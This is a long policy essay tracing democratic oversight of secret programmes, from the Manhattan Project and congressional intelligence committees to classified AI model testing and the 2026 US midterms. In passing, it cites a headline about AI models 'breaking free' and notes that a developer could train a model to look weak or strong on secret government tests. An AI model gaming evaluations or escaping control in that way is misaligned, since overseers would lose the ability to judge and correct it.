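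The Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists, advised President Truman on the bomb. It consulted General George Marshall and executives from DuPont, Westinghouse and other contractors, but no sitting member of Congress belonged to it. It recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, later dissented and asked for a warning, but his memorandum was secret, so the public could not take up his argument.

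Voters could in theory have removed the president or elected a Congress that would cut off the Manhattan Project's money, but only if they had known about it. The project depended entirely on Congress for money, but most members had no leverage because they did not know what they were funding. Voters learned of the bomb only after Roosevelt had died, so no election could reward or punish him for building it.

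Voters might well have rewarded him. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing. That is weak evidence of what they would have chosen beforehand, since Gallup asked them just as the war was ending in victory.

### What disclosure changed

Truman announced the bomb and its cost on 6 August 1945, and within two months Congress was arguing over who should control atomic energy. On 3 October Truman urged it to pass the May-Johnson bill, which grew out of the Interim Committee's draft. The bill would have given sweeping powers to a part-time commission on which military officers could serve. Atomic Archive recounts that Groves and Bush told the House the powers were necessary, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, accepted the bill despite misgivings. Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge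 laboratories objected to continued military influence and heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy, and they went to Washington to lobby against it.

Truman then changed sides. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, after the Army's supporters had won the military a formal advisory role. The Atomic Energy Act transferred the project to a commission of five civilians, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress also set up its own Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Military control, unchallenged during three years of secrecy, ended less than seventeen months after the project was announced. Voters had little direct part in this change, which was mostly the work of insiders who were free to speak once the project was no longer secret.

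In the same Act, Congress made much of the secrecy permanent. All information about the design of atomic weapons became "restricted data", secret from the moment anyone produced it unless the commission released it. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty. Unlike in 1944, Congress had debated this rule in public.

### Whether voters can consent to a secret

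The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in his 1999 essay "Democratic Secrecy" that citizens cannot hold officials to account for what they cannot see, but that some policies citizens might want would fail if the government announced them. A public vote on the atomic bomb in 1942 would have told Germany what the United States was building.

Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two answers in Thompson's essay. One is that secrecy must be necessary to the policy. The other is second-order publicity about first-order secrecy, meaning the government may hide certain facts as long as the public can openly debate what it hides and why. In an earlier book with Amy Gutmann, Thompson had already stated the second answer as a rule that the government may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is withholding details.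 Citizens can then judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards.

The wartime project failed this test because the policy was secret too. The Act of 1946 came much closer to passing. Roosevelt could also have tried a middle course, in which Congress debated how much the War Department might spend on undisclosed weapons, and which members should inspect the work, without mentioning uranium.

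In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that rules such as Gutmann and Thompson's would restrain anyone. Somebody has to decide how much harm a disclosure would do, and only the executive has the information. Sagar likens this to asking a suspect to supply the evidence. Even a general explanation can give something away, so the executive will also decide how much explanation is safe. His example is the budget of the American intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had told Congress that publishing a single figure would soon lead to a debate about the details. The government has published a yearly total since 2007, and the details have stayed classified apart from leaks. So Colby exaggerated, and Gutmann and Thompson's rule is more workable than Sagar allowed, although voters learn very little from one total.

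Sagar is more convincing on the problems with the alternative, in which a few legislators inspect secrets on everyone's behalf. Members of a secret committee can't take their worries to the public, so voters can't tell whether they are doing the job. If the president's party has a majority, it may protect him, and if his opponents do, they may use secrets against him. The 1944 arrangement avoided the partisan problem because Stimson told the leaders of both parties. But those leaders had no staff or independent expert to help them, and the most admired general in the country was asking them for money.

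Judging officials once the secret is out also has a weakness, because nobody can say in advance when disclosure will become harmless, and the executive usually decides when it has. Statecraft's interviewer notes that about a third of the project's official history remains classified eighty years later. Sagar also recalls Tocqueville's warning that democracies often learn from their mistakes too late.

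Another defence of the programme's secrecy, made by the writer Gabriel Schoenfeld, is that self-preservation is a democratic government's first task and that the bomb's contribution to it outweighed the loss of accountability. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Dorota Mokrosinska replies that a threshold of necessity tends to move, because officials who may break a rule in an emergency can describe the next threat as an emergency too. She prefers to say that such secrecy may be *vindicated*, meaning that citizens looking back have no reason to regret it, although no principle authorised it in advance.

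The project's history supports her worry. Fear of a German bomb was the original reason for the haste and secrecy. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission in Europe found that Germany was nowhere near having one, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The work continued, now aimed at Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the German threat had gone. Voters and nearly all of Congress could not question whether the bomb was still necessary, because they did not know about the project.

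In Sagar's account, democracies mostly discover abuses of secrecy through leaks to the press. He finds this unsatisfactory, since leaks are illegal and readers cannot check an anonymous source. Noden (2016), in *Politics*, reports Sagar's later view that a leak is justified only if, broadly, it reveals an abuse of power, rests on strong evidence and avoids disproportionate harm to public safety. A leak about the bomb in 1944 would probably have failed the first condition and certainly the third. Leaks may expose crimes, but they are a poor way to put a lawful and momentous choice before voters.

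### Whether an AI programme could be hidden now

Congressional staff and members told Edmondson that nobody could keep a secret like the one of 1944 again, because some legislator would rush to tell the press. She was less sure. The few senior members who receive such information tend to guard it, and the United States now has a permanent "black budget" for secret activities. The journalist Tim Weiner traces its origin to the "Expediting Production" line.

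AI work leaves plenty of physical evidence. A large data centre needs permits, a grid connection and a great deal of electricity, and satellites can photograph it. But the plants in Tennessee and Washington State were visible too, and the government hid their purpose. An outside observer can estimate a data centre's computing power but cannot tell what model its owner is training. A government might not even have to build a data centre, since it could rent capacity from a commercial provider under an ordinary contract.

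Private ownership makes secrecy harder, though perhaps less than it seems. DuPont and Union Carbide ran plants for the Manhattan Project and kept the secret, but they did so in wartime, with censors watching the press. Today's AI companies have to attract customers and investors, and their researchers often change employers. Yet a company can use a model internally before the public knows about it. A 2025 California law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but exempts them from public-records requests. Even insiders may miss things, as OpenAI's engineers did with the network traffic of May 2026.

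Proposals for a state-run AI project have so far been public. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that would match or surpass people at most mental work. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform. Voters therefore know far more about these plans than voters in 1944 knew about the Manhattan Project. But a government can announce an AI programme and still conceal how capable its models are and what it does with them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House and AI companies were developing secret safety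 measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Federal agencies have also begun classified testing of models.

Such secrecy may keep information from voters but not from rivals. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, and Stalin knew about the project before Truman did. An AI project would probably need far fewer people than the 120,000 on Patterson's payroll, so fewer could talk to a reporter, but a single informant could still pass its secrets to a foreign intelligence service.

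Concealing a large national AI programme for five years would be very difficult, but concealing a sharp advance in its models' capabilities for six months looks quite feasible. Americans elect a new House only every two years, so those six months could pass without an election.

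## Congress and the intelligence agencies, from the Church Committee to classified AI

In 1944 the War Department decided which legislators would be told about the atomic bomb, and how much. Since the 1970s Congress has had a permanent version of that arrangement, in which two small committees supervise the intelligence agencies on behalf of members and voters who cannot see the secrets. One of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, now decides which AI models are powerful enough for the government to examine before release. The committees are therefore the overseers best placed to learn what the government does with AI in secret.

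Until the mid-1970s, Congress oversaw the CIA only through a few subcommittees that met with it occasionally and asked little. Leverett Saltonstall, a senator on one of them, said in 1956 that the agency was willing to talk but that there were subjects he would rather not know about. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and the Senate set up an inquiry under Frank Church of Idaho. The Church Committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and opened Americans' letters, that the FBI had tried to wreck lawful political groups, and that the NSA and its predecessors had collected private telegrams for thirty years. The committee's archive became eligible for public release only in October 2026, subject to a declassification review, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S.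 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

### How the committees work

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 requires the heads of the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned operations. The act specifies that operations do not need the committees' approval. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee.

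The committees' main power over the agencies comes from the bill they write each year to authorise spending. The amounts are in a classified schedule that has the force of law. Any senator may read the schedule under the committee's rules, but the public sees only a single total, which was $81.9 billion in the request for 2027. Private objections sometimes work too. In 1983 newspapers reported that the CIA had dropped a plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after both committees opposed it.

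The Iran-Contra affair showed the limits of this power. In 1984 Congress cut off money for the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. White House staff got around the cutoff by funding the rebels with donations from foreign governments and private citizens, and later with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. In January 1986 President Reagan approved the arms sales in writing and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress, ignoring the duty to notify legislators. They found out ten months later from a Lebanese magazine.

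The eight leaders normally attend their briefings without staff and may not discuss them with colleagues. In 2010 Congress required the president to give written reasons for restricting a briefing, to reconsider the restriction after 180 days, and to give the other committee members a general description of what he was withholding. That last rule resembles Gutmann and Thompson's idea that the government may hide details but not the fact that it is hiding them, though the rule requires disclosure only to committee members.

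The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for anything they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A member of an intelligence committee who did the same would probably lose their committee seat, and the agencies would then have a reason to tell the remaining members less.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

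Congress had already created a stronger committee than these. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which lasted from 1946 to 1977, had nine members from each chamber and could send its own bills to both, a power joint committees normally lack. The phrase "fully and currently informed" comes from the 1946 Act that created it. From 1954 the Pentagon also had to keep the committee informed about its atomic work. Members had time to learn the subject, and Chet Holifield of California served from the beginning until 1974.

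In late 1960 Holifield led a group to inspect American nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, including Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At one base Agnew saw German aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier. The group reported its alarm to the new president, John Kennedy, and in June 1962 he ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. Nobody outside the programme could have complained about those bombs. The committee found the problem because it could visit the base with a physicist who understood what he saw.

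The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's closeness to the nuclear programme also made it a poor critic. The committee wanted more weapons and more nuclear power stations, and its experts mostly came from the laboratories that built them. By the 1970s opponents of nuclear power saw it as the industry's ally, and Congress divided its work among ordinary committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called intelligence oversight "dysfunctional". It suggested either a joint committee on the atomic model or one committee in each chamber with power over both policy and funding, but Congress adopted neither.

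### Patrols, alarms and the missing complainants

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained in 1984 how Congress can control most agencies while seeming to inspect them so little. They contrasted police patrols, in which a committee looks for wrongdoing by examining a sample of an agency's work, with fire alarms, in which Congress lets citizens, companies and interest groups raise complaints and steps in when they do. Fire alarms take less of a legislator's time, and settling a voter's grievance earns the legislator credit at home.

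Secrecy keeps people from learning what an agency has done to them, so they can't complain about it. A farmer knows when the Agriculture Department has refused him a payment, but a person doesn't know when the NSA has copied his telephone records. Secrecy also makes it hard to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their calls. Congress therefore has to look for abuses itself, in the field where they are hardest to find.

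Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in her 2011 book *Eyes on Spies* that legislators have little reason to oversee intelligence agencies closely. Few voters choose candidates based on intelligence policy, interest groups in the field are scarce and weak, and members cannot publicize secret work. Members also lack expertise, partly because both chambers limited how long they could sit on the intelligence committees, so many fewer served long spells there than on the armed services committees. The Senate dropped its limit after the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, but the House kept one. Zegart also pointed out that separate appropriations committees control funding, so an agency that dislikes an intelligence committee's decision can appeal to them.

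Her argument best explains ordinary, tedious supervision. It explains less well why some members of these committees have spent years on a single inquiry with no obvious electoral benefit, as senators did when investigating the CIA's prisons.

### Telephone records and CIA prisons

Two programmes that began after the attacks of September 2001 tested the committees under pressure.

| | NSA telephone records | CIA detention |
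|---|---|---|
| Programme begins | October 2001 | September 2001; first important prisoner, March 2002 |
| Committee leaders told | October 2001 | September 2002, about the interrogation methods |
| Full Senate committee told | May 2006 | September 2006 |
| Government admits it publicly | June 2013 | September 2006 |
| Programme ends | November 2015 | January 2009 |
| Congress changes the law | June 2015 | November 2015 |

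The NSA collected the numbers, times and lengths of a large share of American telephone calls, but not the conversations. It did so at first on the president's authority alone, and from 2006 under orders from a secret court. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on the wider surveillance programme that included these records. He wrote to Vice-President Cheney by hand that he could not judge the programme because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. He felt able to do no more than send the letter and keep a sealed copy.

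*USA Today* reported the collection in May 2006, but telephone companies denied parts of the story and the government would not confirm it, so the issue faded. In 2011 Congress renewed the provision of the Patriot Act on which the secret court relied. The Justice Department had written a classified explanation for every member, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House, which included dozens of newcomers. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew, could only warn that when Americans learned how the government read the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

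In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the court's order to the telephone company Verizon.

The leak gave complainants the proof they had lacked, so Verizon customers could now sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act did not permit the programme. The provision expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day President Obama signed a law that ended bulk collection. Congress got its chance much as Parliament had with the East India Company, because a legal power expired on a known date and the executive wanted it renewed.

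Defenders of the committees answer that the committees did their job, since they knew about the programme, a majority supported it and the law required nothing more. That is largely true, but the members who knew were satisfied by claims about foiled plots that an independent privacy board later checked. In January 2014 the board reported that it could not find one case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

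The CIA's detention programme led to a far more determined inquiry. The agency held at least 119 people in secret prisons and subjected many of them to brutal interrogation that the Senate committee's chairman later called torture. It told the committee's two leaders about the methods only after using them, and the other members learned of them a few hours before President Bush spoke about the prisons on television. In 2009, after a newspaper revealed that the CIA had destroyed interrogation videotapes, the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of documents and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. The report concluded that the methods had not been an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had misled Congress, the White House and the Justice Department.

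The CIA disputed much of this. Republican members complained that the staff had interviewed nobody. This was a real gap, but the staff could not question people who were under criminal investigation. The committee's final vote in 2012 was 9 to 6.

The agency also controlled the staff's workplace, a CIA building where they read the documents on computers that the CIA supplied. In early 2014 it emerged that CIA employees had searched the committee's part of the system. The agency's director, John Brennan, at first denied it. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access, and Brennan apologised, but a review board that he appointed recommended no punishment. The committee published a summary of its report that December, five years and nine months after voting to begin the investigation. A newly elected president had ended the programme almost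 six years earlier, two days after taking office.

### AI in the classified world, 2026

President Trump set up the government's testing scheme on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence for new models.

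Three days later he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026), which covers the government's own use of AI in defence and intelligence. It orders the agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and to ensure that no supplier can disable a system the armed forces depend on, an issue central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agency heads who keep a contract with a company that breaks the policy must report the exception to two White House aides. A classified annex was due within 90 days. Neither document mentions Congress.

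Officials finished the testing framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. It was still unpublished in September, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model.

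Under this programme, the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to examine, and it also wants them for its own work. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", ExecutiveGov reported. He would not name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that month that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

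In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist defended the secrecy. He argued that the scheme mainly gives the government early warning of what is coming, which helps it attack and defend networks and is worth keeping private. He added that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, but conceded that secret tests of drugs or cars would not inspire confidence. His case justifies hiding the test questions, since a developer who saw them could train a model to look weak or strong, but it does not justify hiding who makes the decisions or how many models they have examined.

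Five Democratic senators pressed those points on 3 August in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Their main example was a Commerce Department order of 12 June requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models worldwide. The department and the company negotiated in private for eighteen days before the restrictions ended. The senators called the process opaque and ad hoc, and asked nine questions, including which officials made such decisions, under what legal authority, and whether independent experts could take part in the tests.

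One of the five, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and so belongs to the Gang of Eight. He may have received private briefings, and a public letter also applies pressure. Still, he was publicly asking for facts that the 1980 law was meant to give him confidentially. The government could also argue that the law doesn't apply, because an export order to a private company is not an intelligence activity.

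Military use raises a similar complaint. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) objects that the Pentagon agreed with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks without telling Congress or the public how it uses the tools or what limits the contracts contain. The armed services committees supervise the Pentagon and the intelligence committees supervise the spy agencies, but the Pentagon and the spy agencies may use the same model. The Senate Intelligence Committee has already complained that separate compartments for military and intelligence programmes impede its oversight of space, and classified AI could easily be divided in the same way.

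Congress has started to write reporting duties into law, though slowly. The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025 and included that year's intelligence act, created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to produce long-range forecasts, as Fox News' *Congress unveils $900B defense bill targeting China* reported. The intelligence bill for 2027 goes further. The Senate committee approved it in May by 14 votes to 3, with several amendments from Mark Kelly, another of the letter's five signatories. Under its AI provisions, the director of national intelligence would have to:

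- report to the intelligence committees on any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it;
- review how the agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal attack;
- require clear labels on any AI output that informs such targeting.

The House version, which the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed in July, would establish the NSA's AI Security Center in law and forbid the agencies to conceal financial information from the committees. To become law, both bills still needed votes in each chamber and the president's signature. According to the Senate committee's summary, none of the eleven AI sections would require the NSA to hand over its test results for particular models.

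Congressional oversight also depends on who does the reporting. Someone who helped write the 2004 intelligence reforms complained in The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* that the president had put a housing regulator, Bill Pulte, in charge of the intelligence agencies without a Senate hearing. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Presidents of both parties have claimed that their close advisers need not testify to Congress, so moving work into the White House makes it harder for the committees to oversee.

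### What supervising a classified model would take

A committee now learns about a model it is supposed to supervise only if an agency or a company decides to mention it. A first step would be to notify the committee automatically whenever the NSA designates a covered model or any agency puts one to a new classified use. The Senate bill's advance reports would come close to this for the intelligence agencies, but not for the Pentagon.

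The committee would then need staff who can interpret test results. If officials report that a model failed nine out of ten hacking tasks, the model might be harmless, or the testers might have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a version with its safeguards switched on. To tell which, staff would need to see the tasks and test conditions and rerun some of the tasks. Congress had technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed that office in 1995. The Senate bill would open a government test-bed to company and university researchers, and a committee could ask for the same access for its staff. Those staff would also need to be allowed into the restricted briefings, or members would be in Rockefeller's position again.

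The detention inquiry showed that those staff should not work on equipment the agency controls. The committee also should not depend entirely on experts from the laboratories it supervises, or it may end up promoting AI as the Joint Committee promoted nuclear power. Engineers and evaluators inside the programme are the nearest thing to fire alarms that classified AI will have, because a person harmed by a secret model will seldom know that one was involved. The Senate bill would help them a little by requiring inspectors general to tell a whistleblower within seven days how to contact the committees securely.

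The agencies could fairly object that wider access means more people who could leak. But the government already shares some of these secrets with company staff, and the Senate committee wants quicker security clearances for AI vendors and researchers, so it would be odd to leave out the overseers' own scientists.

A well-informed committee would still need some way to make officials listen. Neither of the June directives has an expiry date, so the president never has to ask Congress to renew them. Surveillance powers do expire, and Congress has used the deadlines, though clumsily. On 14 June 2026 it let Section 702, a major power to collect foreign communications, run out during a quarrel over an unrelated voter-ID bill. An expiry date on the money for classified AI would force a similar negotiation if the agencies could not get their models without that money, but the testing scheme gives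 them access to new models without buying them.

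## The United States midterm elections of 2026

By 2026 American voters had heard a great deal about AI and candidates argued about it openly, whereas voters in 1944 did not know that their government was building an atomic bomb. In the midterm elections on 3 November, held halfway through the president's four-year term, voters filled every seat in the House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 seats in the Senate.

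The Democrats won both chambers of Congress from the Republicans, who had held 53 Senate seats and, according to Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026), a House majority of 218 to 212. The morning after the vote, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported 54 Senate seats for the Democrats and 44 for the Republicans, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided, and 228 House seats to 139, with 68 undecided. President Trump wasn't on the ballot and cannot run again in 2028, so voters could punish only his party.

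### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds of voters in the same poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit (2026) reported. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), said AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 per cent. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 per cent named AI as their most important issue.

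The results are compatible because the questions differ. A voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may name "cost of living" rather than AI. The 56 per cent figure therefore overstates how many people voted on AI, and the 1 per cent figure understates how many cared about it.

It is harder to tell whether AI changed any votes. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. But the direction of cause is uncertain, since people who already preferred the Democrats may have adopted the party's view. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found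 that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their community and still voted Republican.

CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, driven largely by the economy. Voters have to use one vote for a member of Congress to express their views on prices, the war with Iran, the president and AI. Like Hirschman's departing customers, they can show that they are unhappy but not why.

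### Voting on data centres

Local ballot results were much clearer. Mills reports 41 contests on data centres, in which voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large projects. Other counts range from just under 40 to 45, probably because the trackers disagree about which measures qualify. Some of the Ohio measures, for instance, were attempts to recall officials who had supported data centres.

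About half the contests were in Ohio. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Trenton banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts with 80 per cent of the vote, and that Perry approved restrictions with 87 per cent. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half the measures. It also cites a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1.

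Most of these measures apply before a project is approved, so they do little to companies that already have permission. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and those with permits will mostly go ahead. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that the limits may even help owners of existing centres, who will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. A town that refuses a data centre also has no say over the models a company trains elsewhere.

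### Two funding networks

Two networks with opposite aims for AI regulation spent money on the congressional races through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules instead of state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
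| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The sums raised come from federal records reviewed by Scripps News (2026). The spending figures and results come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Public First supplied its own spending figure.

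Other published totals measure different things. Leading the Future announced about $100 million of backing at its launch in August 2025 and later said donors had committed $140 million, but neither figure measures spending. Brockman gave the network $25 million in 2026. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, put political giving by Brockman and his wife at $50 million and by Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million, mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk outspent everyone, with estimates of his total ranging from $445 million to $474 million. About $224 million of that went to Texas, where the Democrats won almost every statewide race.

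The networks' fiercest contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written his state's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future targeted him in one of its first advertisements (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). He lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June 2026, after the network had spent about $8 million against him. He blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone cannot explain his defeat. Leading the Future also lost some support because of its victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again.

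Leading the Future won 85 per cent of its races and Public First 59 per cent, but these rates are weak evidence of influence. A group that backs 40 candidates with a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight with an even chance can expect about 43 winners out of 48, or 90 per cent, even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future spent widely on candidates in safe seats. Its clearest test in the general election was South Carolina, where a group linked to it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

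Giving to a likely winner can still buy access, which is especially useful to a donor who wants Congress to do nothing, but it doesn't always buy agreement. The network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

### The state laws and their authors

Two state lawmakers won seats in the House with Public First's help. Scott Wiener had written California's law on advanced models, and Manny Rutinel had sponsored a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by automated systems. Several state legislatures had passed AI laws while Congress was still debating the issue.

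| State | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; fines up to $1 million |
| Illinois, amendment to the Human Rights Act | 1 January 2026 | Employers tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and may not use it in ways that discriminate |
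| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Voters can influence these laws through their state legislators and governor, though a governor can veto a bill the legislature has passed. In 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill of Wiener's that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The fines in the California and New York laws are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies they cover. The laws are useful mainly because state officials learn of incidents that companies might otherwise keep secret.

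### What the new Congress can do

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair every committee and be able to issue subpoenas. The senators who questioned the secret testing scheme in August did not have that power. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that subpoenas to technology executives would be extensive. An executive who ignored one would risk prosecution for contempt of Congress, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to bring such cases.

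Passing legislation is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats would need votes from four to six Republicans, depending on the results in Alaska and Mississippi. If the president vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. With 54 senators of their own, the Democrats would need 13 Republicans in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman reminded supporters of regulation about the 60-vote requirement soon after the election.

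Those same obstacles protect state AI laws. The industry and the White House want Congress to override them with a single national standard, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which doesn't require Congress. The Cato Institute objects that a law passed in Sacramento or Albany can end up governing companies and users across the country. People in Texas can't vote for California's legislators. But if Congress overrode the state laws without passing strong rules of its own, neither Congress nor the state legislatures would be supervising the developers.

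Spending bills offer Democrats more leverage than an AI safety law, because the president doesn't need such a law but his departments need new money every year. Congress could refuse to fund particular military uses of AI, or make the money conditional on reports about them. If Trump vetoed the bill, he would also risk the rest of the military's budget.

### Whether voters reward prevention

Elections are supposed to hold governments accountable through what political scientists call retrospective voting, in which people judge a government by its record. The evidence on retrospective voting gives reason to doubt that voters will reward politicians for preventing an AI disaster.

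In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, but the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million on preparedness.

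Healy and Malhotra saw this as short-sightedness, but Sean Gailmard and John Patty later showed that sensible voters might do the same. Voters can see that relief has arrived, but they often can't tell useful preparation from waste or favours to contractors. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because better information would help uninformed voters more than careless ones. Either way, a politician who makes an AI developer fix a dangerous model can't show voters who would otherwise have died.

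In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters mostly follow group loyalties, judge the economy by the last few months, and punish leaders for events that nobody could control. In their best-known example, shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916 cost President Woodrow Wilson about three percentage points in the beach counties. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined fatal shark attacks across American history and found little evidence that they generally affect elections. They also showed that the 1916 result depended heavily on how the analysts set up the comparison. Achen and Bartels defended their finding.

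Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg raise a more basic objection. Voters can reasonably change their vote after a disaster that was nobody's fault, because it can reveal whether officials had prepared for it. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that voters responded far more strongly to what officials did about severe weather than to the damage itself. Presidents who refused a governor's request for disaster aid lost votes.

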